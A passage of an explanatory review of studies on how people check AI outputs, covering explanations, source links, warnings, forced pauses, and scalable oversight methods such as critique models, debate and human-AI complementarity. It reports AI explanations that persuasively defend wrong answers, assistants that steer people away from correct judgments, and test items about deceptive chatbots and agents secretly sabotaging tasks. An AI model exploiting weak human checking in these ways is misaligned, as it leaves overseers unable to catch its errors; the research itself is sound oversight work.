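| AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 25 seconds | 4.2 |

People with explanations missed more than twice as many errors as people with the article, and they were just as confident. Most of this difference doesn't show up in overall accuracy, because people with explanations rejected hardly any right answers. Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with passages and 80.8% with explanations, and differences that small could be due to chance.

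Suppose someone has to check 100 such answers, 30 of them wrong. With the whole article, they would miss about 8 errors and reject 6 right answers. With passages, they would miss 6 and reject 11, and with explanations they would miss 18 and reject 1. If rejecting a right answer does one unit of damage and missing an error does ten, the total damage would be 86 units with the whole article, 71 with passages and 181 with explanations. Explanations would save about 13 minutes compared with passages, but 12 more errors would get through.

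The instructions told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. But the researchers had actually asked the model that wrote the answers to justify them. It sometimes argued against a wrong answer instead, and they kept those explanations. The result therefore shows what happens when people mistake a defence of an answer for a check of it. An AI that had tried to find errors might have helped more.

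The researchers also dropped the data for any article where a participant had barely opened the aid. The catch rates therefore apply only to people who looked at the evidence, which most readers don't do.

Irons and colleagues then compared simple answers, such as a location, with answers that combined several facts, such as a list of threats. The type of aid made no clear difference to accuracy on simple answers. On combined answers, people with explanations were less accurate than people with the whole article and accepted more answers. People with passages also seemed somewhat less accurate than those with the whole article, though that difference could be chance. Three paragraphs may not contain everything in a list, and people who can't find part of an answer may reject it. The researchers explored this question after the main analysis, so it needs a separate test. It matters for long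 reports because many of their important claims combine several facts.

### Links and explanations on short answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations and source links. The 308 participants each answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI called Theta suggested an answer to each question and was wrong half the time. Some suggestions came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The researchers had prepared all of these with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

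| What came with the answer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Time when the AI was wrong | Confidence when the AI was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | 53 seconds | 4.9 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | 63 seconds | 5.5 |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% | 83 seconds | 5.4 |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 86 seconds | 5.6 |

With no aid, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. This choice also makes the catch rates unusually low, so the comparisons between rows are more informative than the rates themselves.

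Explanations made people agree more often with right and wrong answers alike. Links helped people tell the two apart, raising the catch rate by ten points and lowering the false alarm rate by six. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the improvement in the catch rate. Every aid raised confidence, though people with links still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

As in the earlier experiments on citations, most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link caught the error 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open any. The gap may partly reflect differences between people who choose to click and people who don't. Most people who opened a link still gave the wrong answer. A link leads to a whole page, and the reader has to find the relevant sentence.

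The links were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues checked them and found that all were real and relevant. Some deep research agents gave links that supported only half of their claims, and links like those would probably help less.

### Evidence without a verdict

Fact-checking tools often show the evidence, the reasoning and the conclusion together. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these parts help people check accuracy. The Google DeepMind team built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Paid raters judged whether single sentences from Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate, and they could do their own research online. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the fact-checker's output or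 none of it.

The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had the lowest confidence. It was correct on only 60.5% of them. Where it was correct, raters who saw only the search results and quotations judged 79.3% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. Where it was wrong, they judged 64.0% correctly, compared with 61.5% for raters without help. That difference could be chance, but the search results and quotations did no detectable harm.

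Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised the first figure to 86%. But when the fact-checker was wrong, these raters did significantly worse than raters with no help. Raters who saw a verdict with only a confidence score also did worse in those cases, although the score was never above about 60%. Search results without the selected quotations made no clear difference either way, so much of the benefit seems to come from selecting the right quotations for the reader.

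These figures measure reliance on the fact-checker, a second AI, so they don't measure how often raters caught Gemini's errors. Jain and colleagues don't report the time taken with each aid separately. Across the ten groups, raters judged about 14 sentences an hour, or one every four minutes.

In another round with the same pool of raters, the quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the hard sentences, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate than they were with no help. Accuracy without help on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, which Jain and colleagues attribute to practice. Weaker raters may also have dropped out, but in either case an aid that helps beginners can be useless or harmful to people who have learned to do the job. Someone who checks one unfamiliar report a year is more like the raters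 in the earlier round.

The confidence scores were more useful for deciding what people should check. The fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the researchers replaced its verdicts on the 280 hard sentences (15% of the total) with the majority vote of unaided raters. Giving the raters quotations raised it to 91.3%. Such gains depend on people being right where the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that this happened on 8.9% of a more varied set of items, where combining human and AI judgments added only 0.4 percentage points.

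### When people do read the evidence

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that explanations increased over-reliance. Its 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI predicted whether it was true and gave its certainty as a percentage. One group also got reasons for the prediction, another got reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third got neither. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same page. They then chose to use the prediction or do more research.

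People used 39.5% of the wrong predictions when they saw an explanation of the prediction, 32.1% when they saw an explanation of the uncertainty, and 35.5% when they saw no explanation. These differences, and the differences in confidence, could easily be due to chance. Overall, participants asked for more research on about 64% of the wrong predictions and 27% of the right ones. These are roughly the rates of caught errors and false alarms, although people who asked for more research hadn't necessarily decided that the AI was wrong.

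The participants used the evidence far more than Kim and colleagues' participants used their links. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened a document. The documents opened inside the page, so reading them took little effort. Participants had up to five minutes per claim, which left time to read, and the fact-checking task may have seemed more serious than a quiz.

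Explanations seem to do the most harm when people read them in place of the evidence, which may explain why the studies disagree about them. Irons and colleagues gave people an explanation with no article to compare it with. Kim and colleagues supplied links, but people opened them only about a quarter of the time. Warren and colleagues' explanations quoted the documents, so readers could compare the explanation with the quotes. One participant said that reading the explanations sometimes exposed errors in the AI's logic.

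The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. With about 70 people in each group, Warren and colleagues could have missed a modest effect, and the group given reasons for the prediction did use more wrong predictions than the other groups. People also read less when they got an explanation. Without one, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. Reading less did little harm with two short documents, but it could do more when the evidence is long and people can use an explanation to avoid reading it.

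Every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped. It does show that people can read evidence and still judge it poorly. The researchers had left out the sources' names, and some participants looked for other signs of quality. Some found evidence more credible when it contained statistics, although they didn't know where the numbers came from.

### How an explanation can persuade without informing

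An explanation usually comes from the same system as the answer being checked, and it supports that answer. If the answer rests on a mistake, the explanation is likely to repeat it. Even when a model could produce an explanation for either answer, it normally produces one for the answer it gave.

A convincing explanation is good evidence for an answer only if the AI is much less likely to write one when the answer is wrong. Suppose 70% of an AI's answers are right, and it writes a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then raise a reader's confidence in the answer from 70% to only 71%. If a search finds a matching passage for 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, finding such a passage should raise the reader's confidence from 70% to about 95%.

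Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Responses with an explanation but no links averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so these ratings did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Responses with links but no explanation averaged 4.45 when the answer was right and 3.90 when it was wrong.

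In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, explanations also raised people's trust in the AI that had supplied the answers. People who saw explanations rated their trust in it at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people who had the whole article. But they trusted the explanations no more than other people trusted the article or the passages. They may have trusted the AI more because they had accepted nearly every answer and concluded that it must be good.

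Some explanations do help people catch errors. A route drawn through a maze did so because a wrong route visibly went through a wall. In a written explanation, the closest equivalent is a contradiction. Three of Kim and colleagues' 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts the share at about half.

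People caught 30.3% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't added the contradictions on purpose, so the three questions with contradictory explanations may have been easier. Even so, about 70% of people accepted an answer that its explanation refuted. A consistent explanation is also weak evidence that an answer is right, because 9 of the 21 consistent explanations supported a wrong answer.

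Asking the AI for more explanation may not help either. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them try again with follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. People changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. The follow-ups seemed to help most when they produced sources. One participant accepted ChatGPT's answer about grains of rice on a Go board, then checked a source and noticed that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

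### Warnings

A warning is easy to add and takes seconds to read. It is useful only if it makes people check more or choose better what to check.

Scientific American describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then used it for both kinds of task. Those warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked the answers. Some said they already trusted AI with mathematics. Others blamed the time limit, which was meant to imitate a real deadline. The reported result is how often students checked, which doesn't show whether they caught more errors.

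Other trials have found little or no benefit:

- Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, had 186 medical students diagnose three ambiguous cases, then showed them a disagreeing opinion labelled as ChatGPT's. With the standard warning on display, students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3% without it.
- Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some secondary school students a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. Students adopted 52.1% of its wrong suggestions on mathematics puzzles, and the text did not reduce this.
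- *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people who read a misleading AI-written article. A simple disclaimer had no effect. A stronger warning lowered people's general trust in AI-written information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning.

The trial with medical students is weaker evidence than its title suggests. The students rarely took the AI's advice, so the warning had little over-reliance to reduce. Both diagnoses fitted each case, so changing one's mind wasn't a mistake, and the trial can't measure how often students caught wrong advice. Its estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

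The experiments on the misleading article better explain why warnings fail. People can come to believe that AI is unreliable in general and still believe the article in front of them. A general warning gives them no reason to doubt one sentence more than another. If they take the warning seriously, they can check everything, which takes too long, or reject more of everything, which raises the false alarm rate. Correcting the article's specific false content worked better, but someone first has to know what is false.

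Several of the experiments that found high over-reliance also included warnings. Virk and Liu put a warning beside every data analysis. Jain and colleagues reminded raters in several places that the fact-checker could mislead them, but raters still followed its wrong verdicts.

Warnings about a particular answer are more promising. Irons and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." lowered trust in an AI and made users more accurate. In Warren and colleagues' study, participants used 62.6% of predictions marked as more certain and 46.5% of those marked as less certain. Such warnings help only if the AI's certainty is a good guide to its accuracy, and they wouldn't expose an error it makes confidently.

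### Forced pauses

Some people hardly think about an AI's output before they use it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 77 people answered a quiz, summarised an article or planned a trip with an AI that gave them plausible false information. Those who relied on the AI most tended to skip reading the task carefully and to copy whole paragraphs.

A forced pause makes people stop and think before they accept an AI's answer. Researchers call these pauses cognitive forcing functions and borrowed the idea from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice. One method is to make people commit to their own decision before they see the AI's. The forced pauses reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people disliked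 the most effective versions, which they found complex and frustrating.

That creates a problem for companies that build AI products, because users who find a pause annoying can switch it off or choose a different product, and a company that relies on user ratings might remove it. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer is also better suited to a choice between two diagnoses than to a 30-page report. For example, a non-expert can't write their own version of a tax program before looking at the AI's.

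Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, adapted the method to longer work. They gave 214 people writing tasks, such as analysing a long set of product reviews. An AI produced a plan, listing the steps it would take, and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to answer short questions about what the plan took for granted. A second group had to answer questions about how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group got both sets, and a control group got none.

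The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Using both sets together offered no advantage and may have been worse. In separate interviews with 12 people, however, participants considered the questions about changing a step more helpful, so people's preferences were a poor guide to effectiveness, as in 2021.

It makes sense to pause users at the plan because it is shorter than the draft and is about what they want. If the shop owner is asked what the plan for the promotional-code box assumes, they might notice that it applies the discount to every product. But the code can still be wrong when the plan is right, as with the discount that never changed the total.

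Any forced pause also needs a test of false alarms, since people who feel pushed to find something wrong may reject good work.

In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a tool for food scientists that shows the facts an AI has retrieved before it shows the AI's answer, so users can examine the evidence while they wait. Six researchers tried it, and some traced discrepancies back to the evidence. The study had no comparison group and was too small to measure how often users catch errors.

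### From single claims to long artifacts

Most of these trials used very short material. Jain and colleagues' raters judged one sentence at a time, Kim and colleagues' participants read at most a paragraph, and Irons and colleagues' participants checked one table entry at a time. Warren and colleagues gave people two documents to read but only one claim to judge. The layout with separate steps that helped some marketing professionals was tested on short data analyses. The trial of questions about an AI's plan used a whole draft, so it comes closest to the work people now delegate. None of these trials had people check an app, a multi-part design or a report with dozens of citations.

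Retrieved passages are probably the most promising aid for long reports because they make each check quicker. At 33 seconds each, checking 60 citations would take about half an hour. The time saved over reading whole documents may be larger than in the experiment, where one article covered five answers, because each citation in a report may lead to a new document.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many citations are wrong. If the rates from the experiment carried over to a report with 3 wrong citations out of 60, a reader with passages would catch two or three of them but also reject about nine good ones. If 31 were wrong, which matches GPT-5.4's error rate, the reader would catch about 25 and reject about five good ones. People might also read less carefully by the fortieth citation than they did in a 17-minute experiment.

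Users can't easily tell from passages what is missing. In an early version of the food-science tool, if someone asked why spinach is good for gout, the system would look up gout but fail to recognise spinach as a food to search for. The only sign was that spinach didn't appear in a table of search terms. Lee and colleagues conclude that people can't verify information missing from both the search results and their own knowledge.

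Passages also don't show whether the parts of a design fit together. One passage could support the choice of the cabin's battery and another the choice of its inverter, even though the two don't match.

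## Trials of AI assistants that help people judge AI outputs

A source link or written explanation is fixed, but an AI assistant can answer questions about an output, criticise it or argue against it. It might therefore help people judge work they can't check by reading a passage. AI safety researchers also want this help for training models. RLHF relies on people to recognise good answers, which gets harder as models take on work that few people can judge. Methods meant to let people supervise AI on such tasks are called scalable oversight.

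### Asking the model questions

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of the simplest method, letting people chat with the model. The researchers chose tasks on which they expected the model to do better than the participants but worse than experts. Participants therefore had to judge answers they couldn't have produced, but the researchers could still mark the results.

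One task used multiple-choice exam questions, some at professional level. The other used questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes to answer. Participants could ask the model anything.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

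People using the model scored higher than the model alone or people working unaided, which encouraged researchers to study the problem further. But the human results come from only eight people, because Bowman and colleagues hired ten and left out two who did so well unaided that they didn't need the model. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model. Most people who use AI for real work don't get that feedback.

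*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the conversations and suggests a simpler reason for the gain on exam questions. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and followed the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows 40 of 100 answers and guesses the others from four options, scoring 55 on average. A model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. Together they score 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 76, without the person finding any flaws in the model's reasoning. In a field where the person knows nothing, the same strategy scores 60, the same as the model alone.

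The conversations fit this account. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving right answers and 5.6 before giving wrong ones, and were most accurate when they sent none. However, hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the pattern doesn't prove that people used this strategy.

The stories were fiction, so prior knowledge can't explain the gain on them. Some participants asked the model for a quotation and then searched the story for it. The gain on the stories is the more promising result for non-experts because participants could check the model against the text.

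### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on harder questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. In the first experiment, 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answers. A second group, who also saw the model's arguments for both options, were right 73% of the time, which was not detectably different from the model's own accuracy.

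The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online, or about 16 hours per person. They first saw GPT-4's answer to each question, and knew that its answers were usually, but not always, right. Half of them also got six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

People were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done at least as well by accepting all of them unread.

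Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and took that as confirmation. This is weak evidence, because someone who doesn't know where to find the rule that contradicts a wrong answer will usually find nothing that disputes it. The suggestions could have led participants to the right place, but experts thought only 39% of those for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to help, and participants had no way of knowing which ones.

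Recchia and colleagues tested two simple methods with an older model, and they don't claim that better assistants would fail too. Their standard for any assistant is that people who use it should make fewer mistakes than people who accept everything the AI gives them.

### Critique

In critique, one model reads a question and another model's answer, then comments on specific passages it considers wrong. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to do this for code.

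OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and describe each one. The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT by RLHF. Ordinary RLHF can reward a critique for sounding thorough, but these raters knew where the bug was, so they could tell whether a critique had found it.

Human reviewers from the same pool had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than they did, but it also reported trivial issues and nonexistent bugs much more often. These results are connected because a critic that reports more problems is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one.

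Reviewers who started with CriticGPT's comments and edited them wrote more complete reviews than people working alone. Their reviews had fewer false complaints than CriticGPT's but were no more complete. The reviewers helped mostly by removing bad comments, which requires being able to recognise them. A non-expert, such as a shop owner who gets eight comments on a tax program, may be unable to do this and may have to believe all of the comments or none.

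CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers, most of them not about code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer with the critique gave the answer a much lower rating in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without a critique did so in only 6% of cases. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, since the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. About three-quarters of its reports on these answers didn't reveal a serious problem.

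A critique can also be right that an answer is wrong but misidentify the error. To measure this, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled *FindTheFlaws*, five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with notes on where the errors are. In 80% of the flawed solutions to medical questions, the best model they tested identified the error that experts had found, compared with 34% for a single clinician.

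The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a piece of code but didn't correctly identify its errors. The best model explained what was wrong with the argument 40% of the time, and a human expert did so 26% of the time. The true figures may be higher, because programmers often disagreed about what was wrong and another AI judged whether two descriptions matched. The models date from 2025 or earlier. With any checking tool, a user who acts on an argument like these may change code that works and leave the defect in place.

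### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person who can't settle the question alone decides which copy is right. Each copy can point out the other's false claims and omissions. The method's inventors hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a model trained to win debates would learn to be truthful.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", where the judge hears from a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge, though in practice models' answers are usually right more than half the time.

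Three trials with human judges allow this comparison. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Some of the debaters were people, many from a university debating team, and others were GPT-4. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. The table shows how often the judges were right:

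| Subject and debaters | After a debate | After a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories, human debaters | 84% | 74% |
| Hidden stories, GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| COVID-19 claims, AI debaters | 70.1% (63.2% before) | 60.0% (61.4% before) |
| Little-known developments, Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6% (41.3% before) | 48.8% (51.3% before) |

In the story experiment, debaters could quote a few lines per turn, and the software marked genuine quotations. By the end of a debate between people, the judge had seen an average of 3.5% of the story. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong decision, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence from a dishonest adviser. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to supply that evidence, so debate is one of the few aids that might expose omissions.

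Debates between GPT-4 models had no advantage over a single GPT-4 arguing for one answer, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended a wrong answer and 74% if it defended a right one. Newer models probably defend wrong answers more convincingly, which would make an opponent more useful.

How well debate works also depends on what the debaters know. In Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, short debates didn't help when judges lacked full access to the information. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer directly. One 2026 study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

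### The newest debate results

Carro and colleagues ran the largest of these human trials, with 507 people in five groups. They chose topics such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Each debater then had three turns of up to 100 words.

The debate group's rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is unlikely to be chance, but guessing between two statements would give a score of about 50%, so part of the improvement came from a low starting point. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 90 people and the consultancy group about 80, so the gap between their final scores (57.6% and 48.8%) could be due to chance. The trial is stronger evidence that debate can correct a mistaken belief than that it leaves people with reliable answers.

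Combining several judges' decisions gave better results. When the researchers grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In the groups that judged a debate on the same question, people who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone in those groups.

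None of the five groups in Carro and colleagues' trial was simply shown the answer Claude would have freely chosen, so the trial can't show whether judges do better with an oversight method than with that answer. Claude's answer may have been right more often than the judges were. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues write that they knew of no published trial in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than human judges who saw a leading model's freely chosen answer.

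Debate may be more useful to AI companies in training, where another AI can act as the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with a fairer kind of consultancy, in which nobody forces the adviser to lie. It also cites a study of four oversight games, in which debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen model, but every method worked less well as the overseen model got stronger. When Carro and colleagues tested AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

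### What people can add to an AI's judgment

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, shows how an assistant can make people more accurate but less useful as checkers. Its 416 participants made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items. For some items, they judged whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, or whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task. Other items covered factual knowledge, reasoning, bias and preferences between replies.

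Three people judged each item without AI help, three judged it with one kind of AI help, and three with another. In the results below, the human answer is the most common answer in each group.

Shi and colleagues call the share of items that people get right and the AI gets wrong the opportunity, Ω. The reverse, where the AI is right and people are wrong, is the risk, *R*. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the AI and people working alone, the items divide like this:

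| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

If someone could always pick the right answer whenever either side had it, the combined accuracy would be

ceiling = AI accuracy + Ω = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

The gain over the better of the two sides is the smaller of Ω and *R*, which is 12.7 points here. This gain exists only if people and the AI make different mistakes. If their errors were independent, people would correct 62.5% of the AI's errors, and Ω would be 0.625 × 34.7%, or 21.7%. Ω is actually nine points lower because people and the AI tend to fail on the same items.

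### How help hid a loss

Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

Overall accuracy barely changed with AI help. People working alone were right on 62.5% of items, those with Sonnet's suggestions on 61.7%, and those with Gemini's smaller questions on 64.5%. But on items that the assisting model got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% alone to 20.6% with Sonnet's help, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's.

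People with help made up for this by doing better where the AI was right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. Applying Sonnet's percentages to 1,000 items shows how the changes nearly cancel out:

| | Right when working alone | Right with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 653 items the AI gets right | 498 | 546 |
| 347 items the AI gets wrong | 127 | 71 |
| All 1,000 items | 625 | 617 |

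The 48 extra right answers add nothing for someone who already has the AI's answers, because the AI also got those items right. The 56 lost corrections matter much more, because no one else would have caught those errors. Losing them lowers the maximum accuracy of people and Sonnet combined from 78.0% to about 72.4%.

People working alone judged the unsafe robot plans correctly 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. With help, people wrongly flagged fewer of the safe plans but missed more of the unsafe ones.

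In one item, for example, a user asked a chatbot which eating disorder trend matched "my demographic". The chatbot's answer assumed that the user was male, but it then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people working alone called this statement deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included an argument that it was truthful, and two of the three people who saw the suggestions agreed with that argument.

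Splitting up a question could also keep people from reaching an answer the AI had found. Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director from clues about birth years, but it gave people smaller questions and some suggested facts instead of that answer. The three people who used this help each started from a different suggested fact, and each named a different wrong director.

The study can't prove that the help caused these changes, and Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational. They collected the groups' judgments in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. Sonnet gave one kind of help and Gemini the other, so any difference between the two could come from the method or the model. The AI answers used for comparison weren't always the ones people saw, and on two datasets the AI could search the web when answering alone but not when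 helping people.

Using votes of three people doesn't seem to explain the result, since individual answers changed in the same direction. The effects also varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on the questions about bias, but Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26 points on factual questions that called for a web search.

### Why choosing between people and AI gained little

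If people working alone are right on many items the AI gets wrong, a system could send those items to people and use the AI for the rest. Its accuracy would be

AI accuracy + AI errors that people correct − right AI answers that people replace with wrong ones

Sending every item to people corrects 12.7% of items but introduces errors in 15.5%, which lowers accuracy to 62.5%. The system improves accuracy only if it can find the AI's errors without also sending people too many items that the AI got right.

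Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human groups. Even when they picked the best method for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than that of the humans or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

The models' stated confidence and the agreement among human raters were poor guides to which answers were wrong. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, its confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 68% for Gemini's confidence and 64% for agreement among the human raters.

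Adjusting the scores to match the AI's average accuracy didn't solve this. If a model is right 65% of the time and scores every answer at 65% confidence, its scores match its accuracy perfectly, but people can't use them to decide which answers to check.

People don't always know better than an AI when its answers are inconsistent. When Sonnet gave inconsistent answers to questions about culture and people disagreed with its most common answer, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times. In the same situation on reasoning puzzles, people were right 11 times and Sonnet 17 times. Some of the best chances for people to correct Sonnet came when its answers were consistent. On unsafe robot plans, one method kept 39 of Sonnet's errors that people would have corrected, because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times.

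Choosing by confidence can work when people are good at the items that are hard for the AI, as it did in the earlier Google DeepMind trial of a fact-checker. But someone would have to show that this holds for a new kind of work before relying on it.

### What a useful assistant has to do

An assistant adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. This limits the value of asking a second company's model. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's and Gemini's errors overlapped more with each other than with people's. A perfect choice between the two models would have been right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% or 79.1% for a perfect choice between people and one of the models. People were less accurate than either model on average, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

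A good assistant should therefore avoid keeping people from noticing what they would have noticed alone. It could ask for the person's judgment before showing its own, or show evidence without a verdict. Both approaches had some success in earlier trials, and Shi and colleagues recommend testing them on answers that the AI is confidently wrong about.

An assistant's objections should also give the person something to test. One program in McAleese and colleagues' paper was supposed to open files only from a folder called "safedir", but it checked only whether the file's location began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. Someone who can't read the code could make a folder called "safedir2", put a file in it and see whether the program opens it. If CriticGPT had only called the check insecure, that person would have had to trust the objection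 without testing it.

Tests also make false complaints less harmful. If the program doesn't open the file, the user has lost a few minutes and can ignore the complaint. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment rarely got such a clear result from their online research, because they didn't know what they would find if the answer was wrong. An assistant could tell them in advance, for example by naming the exception in the law that would reverse the answer.

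The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* account for two ways that even a clear test can fail: the test may let a wrong answer through, or the person may carry it out incorrectly. If the first happens at most 10% of the time and the second at most 20%, the test catches at least 70% of wrong answers. An assistant that suggests a stricter but more complicated test may therefore cause a non-expert to miss more wrong answers.

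None of these trials had non-experts use an assistant to find errors in a complete app or a multi-part design, so nobody knows how large the benefit would be there. Users would still have to tell the assistant what the app or design should do.

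## Automatic checks against requirements the user can read

If a user can state exactly what an app must do, a program can check whether the app does it. The user then reads a few lines of requirements instead of thousands of lines of code. A shop owner can also understand a requirement such as "clicking Apply must change the total".

### Turning a click into a rule

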